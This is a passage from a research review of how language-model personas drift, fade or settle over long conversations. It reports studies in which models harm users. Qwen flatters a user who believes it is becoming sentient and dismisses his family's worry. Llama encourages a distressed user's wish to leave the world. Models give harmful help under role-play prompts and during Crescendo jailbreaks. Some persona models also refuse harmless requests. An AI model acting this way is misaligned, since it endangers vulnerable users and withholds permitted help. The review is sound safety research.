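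At extreme settings, Gemma and Llama switched to a theatrical, mystical voice whatever the role, and Qwen sometimes did too. Gemma, asked to play a judge, wrote that it was the gavel and the scale of justice. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the study that this voice may be common to role-playing in general at its extreme. That would make sense, because the axis runs from the Assistant to the average of all the other roles, rather than to the evil opposite of the Assistant that one might expect from the Waluigi effect. However, an average over hundreds of roles could easily hide such a character.

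The second steering test used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play someone willing to help with a particular kind of harm and then asked a related question. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question. Steering towards the Assistant considerably reduced harmful answers, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to something harmless. Steering away from the Assistant increased them only slightly, perhaps because the prompts had already moved the models most of the way.

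### An axis older than the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also looked for the axis in base models. They ran the base version of Gemma on replies the finished version had written and repeated the analysis. The first direction had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original, and the vectors for individual roles had similarities above 0.99. Because both versions processed the same text, this shows that they represent role-play similarly, but not that the base model would produce it in the same way.

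Lu and colleagues also had two base models continue openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", while steering them with the axis taken from the finished models. Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer with a religious calling. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly or kind. The team concludes that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters from pretraining and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, later. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical study of what counts as an individual in a language model, interprets the result the same way.

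If the main dimension along which characters differ exists before post-training, developers mostly have to move the model to one end of it, and the other characters remain available. This makes it plausible that the default character is only loosely held, but determining how firmly post-training holds it in place requires evidence from conversations.

### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues used three models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, to simulate users. The conversations covered four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI. For each subject they wrote five user profiles, such as a perfectionist graduate student who turns to a chatbot late at night when no therapist is available. Kimi K2 generated 20 topics per profile, which made 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. Each user model held all of these conversations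 with each of three open models, which had no system prompt, for a total of 3,600.

The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but generally stayed within the Assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern appeared in all three models with all three simulated users, with some variation. Llama drifted furthest in philosophical conversations. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice.

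The team also grouped the users' messages by meaning and compared the groups that preceded the highest and lowest projections. Requests for a checklist or a tighter sentence kept the models near the Assistant. Messages that moved them away included a request for rougher, more ironic prose and a demand to know what the air tastes like when the tokens run out. Roose's session with Bing partly fits this pattern, but the view does not easily explain why the chatbot returned to love talk after giving shopping advice, since a practical question should have kept it near the Assistant.

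A low projection late in a conversation may reflect the topic rather than the length, because a topic can put the model far from the Assistant from the start. When Lu and colleagues repeated the measurement with the first direction of persona space instead of the axis, therapy-like and philosophical conversations often trended away from the Assistant, but some started far from it. Some writing conversations also started far away, then moved back. A steady decline may only reflect increasingly intimate messages from the user, since a model's position depended mostly on the latest message. The last points on each curve are also less certain, because the team averaged only the conversations that had reached that turn, which could be as few as ten.

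Lu and colleagues say the drift happens without deliberate attack. But they told the simulated users that the purpose of the role-play was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model, and instructed them to keep talking when a thread ended. People who checked the transcripts found them natural, but a user with that aim may press a chatbot about its inner life harder than most people would. The instruction cannot explain the whole difference between topics, because the simulated users in the coding conversations received it too.

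### A user who thinks the model is waking up

The study's main example of slow escalation is a conversation in which a simulated user becomes convinced they are developing a new theory of AI sentience with Qwen. The team plotted Qwen's projection at each turn. In the early turns Qwen hedged, writing that it was not aware in the way the user was, but adding, "I am not just pattern matching."

The user was not satisfied with the hedging and took up that phrase, replying, "You're not just pattern matching. I can feel it". As the user kept pushing, the projection fell. The user then mentioned that family members were worried. By this point Qwen had moved fully away from the Assistant and replied, "You're not losing touch with reality", adding that the user was touching the edges of something real. When the user brought up the family again, Qwen wrote that the worried relative could not see what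 the user saw, and called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. The projection stayed low for the rest of the conversation.

Qwen's replies became more extreme, and its own early concession gave the user something to build on. But the user's claims escalated too, so the transcript can't show how much of the change came from Qwen's earlier words. It also doesn't show whether the new character had become hard to dislodge, because the user never changed the subject or asked for a sober second opinion.

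Lu and colleagues describe the replies as sycophantic. An Assistant that is too eager to please could have written some of them, so the words alone do not prove that the model had left the Assistant persona. The falling projection is better evidence, and the fall seems to have affected the replies. When the team replayed the same user messages while keeping Qwen's activations within their normal range, its replies were more measured.

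The study includes similar conversations with lonely or distressed users. In one, Llama first described itself as a source of assistance and information, then told a user who had become attached to it that it had never interacted with anyone like them. It later missed clear signs that the user was in danger and encouraged their wish to leave the world behind. Its projection fell slowly throughout. The researchers designed these conversations to resemble situations that might go wrong, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

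In another conversation, Qwen moved back toward the Assistant. The first message told it to play a broker of inside information, which immediately moved it far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's past moved it further away, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After enough explanations, it was back in the Assistant's usual range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently complied with the earlier unethical requests. Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model tends to return to the Assistant, whereas Nardo had expected deviant characters to be the attractors. In this conversation, though, the return depended on the user happening to ask for explanations.

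### Tests on other models and languages

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three models was a frontier model when they published. Only Qwen had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, and they switched its reasoning mode off. They also suspect that a single straight line cannot capture everything about the Assistant. Later work has tested some of these limitations.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis, about the same as between two of their own runs. They then translated the prompts and questions into 30 other languages and built an axis for each. Similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two Swahili runs had a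 similarity of 0.886, so random variation probably does not explain the gap, but nobody checked the machine translations.

Languages with less text on the web generally had axes that were less similar to the English one. In these languages, the model's default replies also lay closer to the role-playing end of the English axis. Perhaps the model starts nearer to other characters when it writes in Swahili, which would fit earlier findings that safety training works less well in such languages. But the English axis is a poor measure for a language whose own axis points in a very different direction. Yoo and colleagues also tested the effect on behaviour by giving Qwen harmful requests together with a harmful character to play. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English one. These results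 support the map in English and show that the model has no single Assistant direction for every language. Since the tests used single prompts, they do not show whether the drift in long conversations replicates.

A simpler objection is that the axis measures tone. A kind reply to a grieving person should sound different from a code review, even if the same character writes both. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared the directions that distinguish personas across several subject areas with those that distinguish styles, such as formal and casual. About 82% of the persona structure lay outside the style structure, but the overlap was still far more than chance would produce, so part of any measured drift could be a change of style. This evidence is indirect, because the paper used a different set of persona directions from Lu and colleagues' axis.

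*ContextEcho* found substantial drift in some newer models during coding sessions much longer than 15 turns, which challenges the idea that coding is a safe subject.

It is also unclear whether a model that moves away from the Assistant loses that character's traits. *Many Are My Names* examined two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features that often correspond to recognisable ideas. It compared the default Assistant with four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories. In Gemma, a feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from each assigned persona. Features for the Assistant's traits were almost absent when the model wrote stories. A role-playing model may therefore keep the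 Assistant's character and add the persona to it. But all four personas were benign, and a hostile one might keep less of the Assistant.

One of the additions is what the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model speaks as a character instead of describing it. A Gemma feature linked to this mode was active in 4% of default replies overall, but in 23% of those to users expressing stress. Some of the replies where it was active included stage directions and other theatrical touches.

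The researchers then ran a small pilot with 12 emotional and 12 neutral conversations of ten turns each. In the emotional conversations, Gemma's feature was strongly active from the first reply and stayed at about the same level. Llama's corresponding feature started at zero, reached the level typical of assigned personas by the fourth turn and then levelled off. Both features stayed almost inactive in the neutral conversations. The researchers had instructed the simulated user to maintain the emotional tone of the opening message, so a change of subject is less likely to explain Llama's rise. The user's messages may still have grown more intense, however.

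Llama's result is some of the more direct evidence that a model can move away from its default over several turns, but the movement stopped early. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama also kept repeating safety refusals, so a model can enter this mode without losing its safety training.

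## The view that long conversations wear characters away

The last of the five views is that any persona, whether a French tutor or a scheming villain, fades as the text that set it up becomes a smaller part of the context. A 500-token system prompt makes up half of a 1,000-token context, 2.5% of a 20,000-token one and 0.5% of a 100,000-token one. The description stays the same, but more and more other text also influences the next reply.

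### Instruction drift within eight turns

The early evidence comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a model, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight turns, one as the user and the other as the chatbot under test. They wrote 100 system prompts, such as an instruction to always reply in French, and gave each one a test question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1, so they needed no judge model. After each conversation, they went back to every turn, replaced the user's message with the test question and had the chatbot answer again, so the test did not disturb the conversation.

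Over 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, followed its system prompt less and less, a decline known as instruction drift. GPT-3.5 did better, but its adherence still fell by about 10%.

The chatbot also gradually began to follow the simulated user's system prompt, which it had never seen. If the simulated user had instructions to be joyful, for example, each of its messages was joyful, and the chatbot could pick that up. But the chatbot also drifted when the simulated user had no system prompt, so a competing instruction was not the whole cause.

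Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier text. Attention is carried out by many small components called heads. For each new token, every head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far, and tokens with more weight have more effect on its output. The team tracked the share of this weight that fell on the system prompt. If a head spread its weight evenly, the system prompt's share would be 50% or 2.5%, as in the example above.

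The share did fall in the plotted attention head, which came from the smaller Llama 2 7B, but in steps. It stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. The dilution arithmetic is therefore only a rough guide, since a long reply adds as much text to the context as a long user message does.

To explain the steps, the team analysed a simplified network. They proved that when it continues its own text, the new tokens stay within roughly the same narrow range of directions as the system prompt's tokens. Unrelated text from a user widens that range, so the system prompt stands out less. If real models work this way, a persona fades mainly because of the user's text. But the proof leaves out several parts of a real network, and part of the analysis treats the user's words as random directions.

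### Forcing the model to attend to its instructions

If lost attention causes the drift, restoring the attention should reduce it. Li and colleagues tested this with a method called split-softmax, which changes the attention weights while the model runs and needs no retraining. It raises the system prompt's share π to a power k between 0 and 1 and scales down the weight on everything else, so that the total is still 1:

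new share = π^k

With k = 0.5, a share of 50% becomes 71% and a share of 2.5% becomes 16%, so the proportional boost grows as the share shrinks.

Split-softmax made the model follow its instructions better, though strong settings lowered its score on a general knowledge test. The team compared split-softmax with two other methods, one that repeated the system prompt before the user's messages and one that amplified the system prompt's effect on the model's predictions. For the same drop in test score, the model generally followed its instructions at least as well with split-softmax as with either alternative.

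This supports the attention explanation less strongly than it might seem, because extra attention could make a model more obedient even if something else had caused the drift. The timing also fits the explanation poorly. Split-softmax gives its largest boost late in a conversation, when the instructions' share of attention is smallest, yet it outperformed repetition at the start and fell behind it in later turns. Perhaps a recent copy of the instructions does something that extra weight on an old copy cannot. The team itself described the attention explanation as a hypothesis.

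### Eight characters over a hundred turns

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, extended the test from eight turns to more than 100, using seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 families. They used the system prompt to assign each model eight fictional characters, one at a time, including Michael Scott from *The Office*. They also ran each model with no persona.

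In some conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The team cut each conversation off at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full length, and asked the same test questions at each point. A judge model scored most of the answers, and it agreed substantially with a human on a sample of 250 ratings.

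The characters faded in both kinds of conversation. The models matched the character's knowledge and style less well and stepped out of the role more often. On a standard personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model without a persona. The team also searched for word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the plain model's, such as "magnificent" for the boastful Gaston. By the last turn, the number of such patterns had fallen by 41%. The characters faded less in larger models.

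All of the conversations fit within the models' context windows, so the models could always read the description of the character. Length alone does not explain the fading either, because the characters faded faster when the user asked for ordinary help than in the interviews, even after the team controlled for the number of tokens. This fits Li and colleagues' idea that unrelated text from the user causes much of the fading.

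The interviews are harder to reconcile with the views that a character's own replies strengthen it. After 50 questions about being a vampire, the context contains many replies in a vampire's voice. Each should count as evidence that a vampire is speaking, or as an example to continue, yet the character still faded. A defender could answer that the occasional reply out of character also counts, and that training made the Assistant the likelier speaker from the start, but even then the character's own replies were not enough to maintain it.

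Newer models also drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, 14 from each side. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student on 18 symptoms. The team left out the models' default personas and students with mild symptoms because earlier work had found almost no drift in them. Characters apparently fade when they differ greatly from the model's default behaviour, which suggests a pull towards the default, not just a general loss of focus.

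### The ANCHOR audit of AI companions

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, depend on a persona lasting for months. In *Best Friends, Not Forever* (July 2026), Venkit, Wu and colleagues published ANCHOR, an audit of 2,008 synthetic conversations with four models. They tested 27 personas, nine conversation schedules and three settings for storing memories. They distinguish persona collapse, in which the chatbot loses its role, boundaries, values or style, from behavioural drift, in which these erode gradually or repeatedly.

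One part of the audit measured the persona through a 102-item questionnaire and judgments of individual turns. The other used 110 multiple-choice questions to test the chatbot's understanding of how the relationship had developed. No model reliably preserved the persona or that understanding. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions averaged 44.4%, and for those about the user's state it was close to the 25% expected from guessing. No memory setting consistently solved the problem.

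The 44.4% figure measures memory, so it does not show that personas had faded by more than half. How much of the persona survived on the questionnaire depended on the model, the aspect of the persona and the model used as judge, and the questionnaire results did not match the judgments of individual turns. These uneven results support the view less strongly than a steady decline in every model would.

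Leins and colleagues describe earlier studies in which models still answered in character when asked directly, although their spontaneous behaviour had drifted away from the persona. A faded persona can therefore remain available to the model. If the same holds for deviant personas, a chatbot that has stopped being hostile could still give hostile answers when asked about its character.

### Drift that levels off

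A persona that fades does not have to vanish. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. They measure it by comparing the model under test with a stronger reference model, GPT-4.1, which reads the same conversation. At each turn they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities for the next tokens differ. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. They then fit a straight line to the changes:

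change in divergence = a + b × current divergence + noise

If b is negative, the expected change shrinks as the divergence grows, and the divergence settles at −a/b, where the expected change is zero. With a = 4 and b = −0.4, for example, a divergence that starts at 0 rises to 4, then 6.4, then 7.8, and levels off at 10. If b were 0, it would rise by 4 every turn. If b were positive, it would rise by more each turn, as it would for a persona that deepened without limit.

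In one experiment, three small or mid-sized open models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed harder and harder for a chattier style. In another experiment, the models played customers with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. For the rewriting task, the team estimated b at −1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, with stable levels of about 20 and 15.

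Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force that pulls a model back when it strays. But values that vary randomly around a fixed average also give a slope of about −1, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The slopes are evidence against runaway drift, since they show that high divergence in one turn did not carry over to the next, but they do not show that a model would recover from a large and lasting change.

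The runs were also only about eight to ten turns long, and the measure can miss drift. The reference model reads the same conversation, so the divergence would stay flat if both models drifted in the same direction.

Longer exchanges between models also settle into patterns characteristic of each model. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, the lists for its last replies fell in a region characteristic of that model, even across different topics. This also happened when both copies had a neutral role instead of a side to defend.

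A conversation can settle into a stable state that is still far from how a helpful assistant behaves. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's report that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols.

### Personas that something keeps renewing

To illustrate this view, suppose a deviant persona keeps 80% of its strength each turn. A single prompt that sets it up with a strength of 10 leaves 3.3 after five turns and 1.1 after ten. If something adds 2 units back every turn, the strength stays at 10, because the additions replace the 20% that is lost.

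The software around a model can renew its persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied AI agents that keep a persona over long periods. While the system kept anchoring the persona, the agents enacted it robustly, though they typically also acknowledged the underlying model. Once the researchers removed the anchor, the conversation so far could either sustain the persona or destabilise it. Occasional reminders do less to remedy drift. When Leins and colleagues restated the student's full description at intervals, each time for a single reply, drift fell by 35% to 38% but did not stop.

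A user can also renew a persona by addressing the chatbot as that character in every message, and another model can renew one too. In Ko and Geiping's debates between different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the debate, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Suppose each reply in character restores some fraction of the persona's current strength. The persona fades if that fraction is less than the 20% lost each turn, and grows stronger without any help from the user if it is more. The erosion view and the views on which bad replies accumulate therefore disagree about how large the fraction is, and it may well differ between characters. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' interviews, the replies restored too little to sustain the assigned characters. The insulting examples in the many-shot experiments had a much stronger effect on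 Claude 2.0, but the experimenters had supplied those examples themselves, with no ordinary conversation in between.

### When fading looks like growth

Training builds the Assistant into the weights, so more text cannot dilute it in the same way. This would explain why models fall back on it when an assigned character fades. But a company's chatbot usually also depends on system prompt instructions, which can have less effect as the conversation grows.

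Suppose a bank tells its chatbot to stay formal and never discuss feelings, but a hundred turns later the chatbot is chatty and asks the customer about loneliness. Perhaps the model has stopped following the two instructions and is behaving as it would have without them. A reader of the transcript might instead conclude that a needy character had been growing throughout the conversation.

Something similar may have happened to Bing. Roose's transcript is roughly 13,000 tokens long, so if Microsoft's hidden instructions had been 500 tokens, they would have made up less than 4% of the text by the end. If the underlying model had little training as the Assistant, as some people suspected at the time, losing the instructions' influence would have exposed a much less settled character. This explanation works less well for the sessions that turned hostile over a single disagreement, because that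 influence had less time to fade.

The two processes can also happen together, with one character fading as another grows stronger. Li and colleagues' chatbot came to follow its own instruction less and the simulated user's more. Distance from the Assistant doesn't distinguish the two processes. Lu and colleagues found that models moved away from the Assistant in therapy-like conversations, which could have happened because the default character weakened, an alternative strengthened, or both.

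A better test would compare the late replies with those of the same model without its system prompt, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did for their assigned characters. The two sets of replies should become more alike if the instructions have merely lost their influence. If a new character has replaced the assigned one, the late replies should show traits that neither the system prompt nor the model's default behavior explains.

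### Whether harmless roles are a fair test

Most of these studies measured harmless behavior, such as speaking French, sounding like a sitcom character or describing an ADHD student's school day. Critics can object that a hostile persona might behave differently. Users tend to respond to insults and threats, which gives the character more to react to, whereas asking for a recipe does little to keep a Michael Scott persona in character.

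Defenders of the view can point out that two of Luz de Araujo and colleagues' characters were dangerous. HAL 9000 is the computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Lestat de Lioncourt is a vampire. The team also tested safety directly, using harmful requests and innocent ones that sounded similar. Models with a persona at first complied with harmful requests more often than the plain model did, but their refusal rate rose toward the plain model's as the conversation went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, initially answered with relish when asked about hurting someone, but after 102 turns it refused outright.

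Supporters of this view can add that a deviant persona should, if anything, fade faster than a harmless one. Leins and colleagues suggest that models' trained preference for agreeable, socially expected replies may pull them away from personas that break social expectations, and a hostile persona breaks more of these than an inattentive student does. But the same preference could sustain a deviant persona when the user wants one, as in the case of the user who was convinced that Qwen was waking up.

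The safety results are harder to interpret because models with a persona also refused more innocent requests as the interviews went on. Gemma, playing the witch Mary Sibley, eventually refused to help stage a massacre for a television show. A return to the default does not obviously explain this, since models with a persona refused more innocent requests than the plain model from the start. Some of the rise in refusals may therefore reflect growing caution in long interviews. The team's main safety figures also average over all eight characters, so they do not isolate the villains.

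More importantly, a system prompt created the villains, and the simulated users asked every character the same prepared questions regardless of the replies. No user took offence at Lestat, argued with him or fell in love with him. The results are good evidence that a deviant persona fades when a prompt sets it up and the conversation then moves on to other things. Sydney's declarations of love, by contrast, arose from the conversation itself, and Roose responded to nearly all of them.

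## Which part of the conversation does the work

By the time a deviant persona appears, the context contains the user's latest message, the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies. Views differ on which matters most. If a conversation is evidence about who is speaking, or a set of examples to continue, the model's own replies should matter most, because they contain the deviant behaviour. If post-training holds the default character only loosely, one message on the right subject could move the model away from that character and the next could bring it back. The work on erosion suggests that the user's messages matter, since assigned characters faded faster when users asked for ordinary help than when they interviewed the character.

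### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues looked for the cause of drift in the simulated conversations they had already placed on the Assistant Axis. For each of their three models, they converted about 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers representing each message's meaning. They then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, to predict from those numbers where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R²). In a second regression, it accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one.

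This pattern is evidence against entrenchment, the idea that a model sinks further into a character with each turn. Suppose a model starts at 10 on the axis and the user demands an account of its inner life. If the effects of such demands accumulate, each might lower the position by 1, so three in a row would take the model to 7. The latest message would then predict the change well but the position badly, because the position also depends on how many demands came before. If each message instead sets the position regardless of where the model was before, the demand might put it at 6. The message would then predict the position well but the change badly, since the change would be −4 from 10 but zero from 6. Lu and colleagues' results look like the second case, which is also how they interpret them.

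The regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because a message also reveals the topic. Drift depended heavily on the topic, so the topic alone would predict position fairly well, and the user's third message might predict it almost as well as the latest. Showing that the latest message matters more would require adding the earlier messages and the model's previous position to the same regression and comparing their contributions.

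A model that entered a deviant persona early and stayed there could also produce these figures. Its position would be low throughout, the user's messages would match it, and the small changes from turn to turn would be mostly noise. Distinguishing this model from one that follows each message requires conversations in which the user abruptly changes the subject.

Lu and colleagues caution that the user's message depends on the conversation. For example, when the user who thought Qwen was waking up repeated Qwen's own phrase, a regression would attribute the resulting shift to the user's message, although the idea came from Qwen. A model's replies can therefore affect its later behaviour directly, as part of its input, or indirectly, by changing what the user writes next.

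In another experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the latest message fixed. They created 2,750 openings by combining 275 roles with 10 harmless questions, and followed each opening with the same 440 harmful questions. Any difference between openings in the rate of harmful answers must come from the earlier context. The model's position after the opening accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate (the moderate correlation mentioned earlier), so earlier context matters even when the final question is the same. But the opening included an instruction to play the role, which was still in context when the model answered the harmful question. That instruction may explain most of the effect, with the model's first reply adding little.

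### Carryover in a chain of refusals

To measure carryover, Simhi and colleagues gave three open models 100 conversations for each of six sets of questions, with 20 turns per conversation. Each conversation opened with a demonstration, which for the refusal tests was a question followed by a flat refusal. They then sorted the model's replies into two states, such as refusing and not refusing, by searching for key phrases, and counted how often each state followed the other. The first column below holds the refusal rates already given for one set of risky requests:

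| | Next reply refuses | Next reply does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After any other reply | 0.33 | 0.67 |

This is the transition matrix of a two-state Markov chain. If the previous reply made no difference, both rows would be the same, and the diagonal entries, from top left to bottom right, would add up to 1. Their sum is called the trace, and it measures carryover:

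trace = 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57 = 1 + λ

Here λ is 0.57, the difference between the two chances of a refusal, 0.90 and 0.33. A reply's influence is multiplied by λ each turn, so about 6% remains after five turns. On this model, even strong carryover fades quickly unless something renews it.

Refusals had the highest traces, at 1.57 and 1.59 on the two sets of risky requests. The traces were 1.14 and 1.33 for sycophancy and about 1.12 for factual errors. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Simhi and colleagues tested only on errors and sycophancy, had traces between 0.99 and 1.40. Replies two and three turns back also added to the prediction, but much less than the latest one.

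Neighbouring questions were similar, and similar questions tend to get similar answers, so these figures could arise without one refusal causing the next. Suppose a model has no memory, so no reply can affect the next. It refuses 98% of requests on some topics, which make up 70% of the questions, and 28% of requests on the rest. If neighbouring questions always share a topic, a refusal will follow a refusal about 90% of the time, and a non-refusal will follow a non-refusal about 68% of the time. These rates almost exactly match the published matrix.

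When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the traces for refusals fell to 1.09 and 1.04. A model with no memory would have a trace of 1 in this test, so a little carryover may remain. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign that history has less influence when a conversation jumps between topics. They may be right, but shuffling also removed the similarity between neighbouring questions, which could explain most of the fall even if the model used history in the same way.

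They also tried to separate the two explanations by holding the question fixed. Using only Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller pool of questions, they selected questions that had come up both after a reply showing the behaviour and after one that did not. The probabilities they report give traces of 1.17 and 1.05 for the two refusal sets. The previous reply therefore still has a visible influence, but λ is only 0.17 and 0.05, compared with 0.57 and 0.59 in the main results. The comparison is rough, because the main results average three models and the selected questions may be unusual ones that were borderline for Llama. About 90% of the repeated questions in one set and 84% in the other got the same result from Llama every time, whatever the preceding conversation, which suggests that the question itself decides most refusals.

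Even this test does not isolate the effect of the model's own words, because conversations that reach the same question after different replies usually contain different earlier questions too. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not strictly prove causation. Developers want models to refuse dangerous requests, so carryover of refusals would strengthen the Assistant. Carryover could sustain a hostile persona in the same way, but the study did not test one.

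### Replacing what the model said

Researchers can test whether a model's own replies cause its later behaviour by rewriting those replies and leaving the user's messages unchanged. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 answered each message with the earlier conversation in context, and a judge model flagged 104 of 729 answers (14.3%) for wrongly carrying something over from an earlier reply.

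The most common problem was that the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply despite a new instruction. For instance, when a user asked one of the smaller models in the study to reflect on some code, it wrote another version instead. Roose had a similar problem when he tried to change the subject. The other common problems were repeated coding mistakes and false facts.

For the 96 answers with these three problems, Huang and colleagues then replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or computer code. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the judge found none of the 96 problems, so the length of the context alone had not caused them.

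Part of the 96-out-of-96 result follows from the design. A model can hardly repeat a false fact from an earlier reply once that reply is gone. Some problems would probably also have disappeared on any second attempt, since the researchers had selected answers that went wrong the first time. The problem also disappeared in all 39 cases in which the model had ignored a new instruction. These cases are more informative, because the model could still have misread the instruction for some other reason.

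In one of the altered conversations, GPT-5.2 apologised for the Wikipedia text, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". It treated text it hadn't written as its own because of where the text appeared. If models generally do this, a hostile reply that an experimenter inserts might influence a model much as one of its own would.

In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (not the team that measured instruction drift) ran a larger version of this test for *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on 627 tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving mathematics problems. A simulated user revealed each task piece by piece over several turns. The researchers then replayed the user's messages with every reply except the last replaced by the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer.

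The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.550 to 0.577 across 2,973 conversations, but the effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's scores fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved. On tasks graded pass or fail, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. A model's earlier replies evidently contain both useful work and mistakes, and deleting them all removes both.

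Replacing a full reply with one word also shortens the context, which might have caused the gain. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the word until it matched the length of the reply it replaced. On 264 conversations, the gain was 0.068 with the repeated word and 0.069 with the single word. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' result that the content of the replies matters more than their length.

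Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. After each replacement, the model rewrote all its later replies. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation made no difference, 31.5% helped and 10.8% hurt. The distance between the replaced reply and the end of the conversation was almost uncorrelated with the effect (−0.005).

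The 63.7% figure probably overstates how often a single reply ruins a conversation. Li and colleagues tried about six replacements per conversation, so each conversation had several chances to improve. On the pass-or-fail tasks, every selected conversation had failed, so a replacement could only help or do nothing. The effects were also somewhat unstable. When they ran 60 of the strongest replacements three times, only 43 gave the same kind of result each time.

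If a deviant persona grew steadily as examples accumulated, each bad reply should strengthen it a little. In these tasks, though, most replies had no effect and a few changed the outcome. Something similar could be true of personas, and one early concession might matter more than twenty later remarks in the same tone.

But Li and colleagues measured task success, not character. A wrong assumption in an early reply can spoil a database query without changing the model's tone or aims, and a model could turn hostile while still writing correct code. Replaying the user's messages also prevents the model's replies from influencing what the user says next. If Qwen had answered only "Acknowledged", for example, its user would have had no phrase to repeat back.

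### Removing labels and hiding replies

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on the five Crescendo conversations where they had found that harmful replies looked increasingly harmless in a model's activations. The tests are about how harm is hidden, but they also bear on whether a model needs to recognise earlier replies as its own.

In the first test, the researchers put the whole conversation, except the final reply, into a single user message. This removed the labels that mark which text came from the model. The share of the final reply that the probe classified as harmful stayed almost the same, and the model still gave a harmful reply in four of the five conversations. The researchers conclude that the models do not give their own messages more weight than a user message with the same content.

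This counts against the idea that a model complies to stay consistent with its own earlier cooperation. It agrees with the earlier finding that steering with directions for the model's own text did not weaken many-shot prompting. It fits less well with GPT-5.2's apology for replies it had not written, but the two results are compatible. A model may use a label to determine which replies to apologise for and still use their content in the same way when the label is missing.

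Removing a label may also not change who the model treats as the text's author. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes to measure which role a model assigns to a passage, and found that style mattered far more than labels. Text in a model's own style still registered as 85% to 98% assistant-like when it was labelled as tool output. The models in the Crescendo test may therefore have recognised their earlier replies by style, in which case the test did not really stop them from treating those replies as their own.

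In the second test, Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the labels but blocked the model's attention to its earlier replies while it processed the final one. In some conversations, the probe then classified more of the final reply as harmful, so the earlier replies had helped make it look harmless. In others the change was much smaller, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages were mainly responsible. If the model could still attend to the earlier replies while processing later user messages, some of the replies' content may have reached the final reply indirectly, and the test would then understate their influence.

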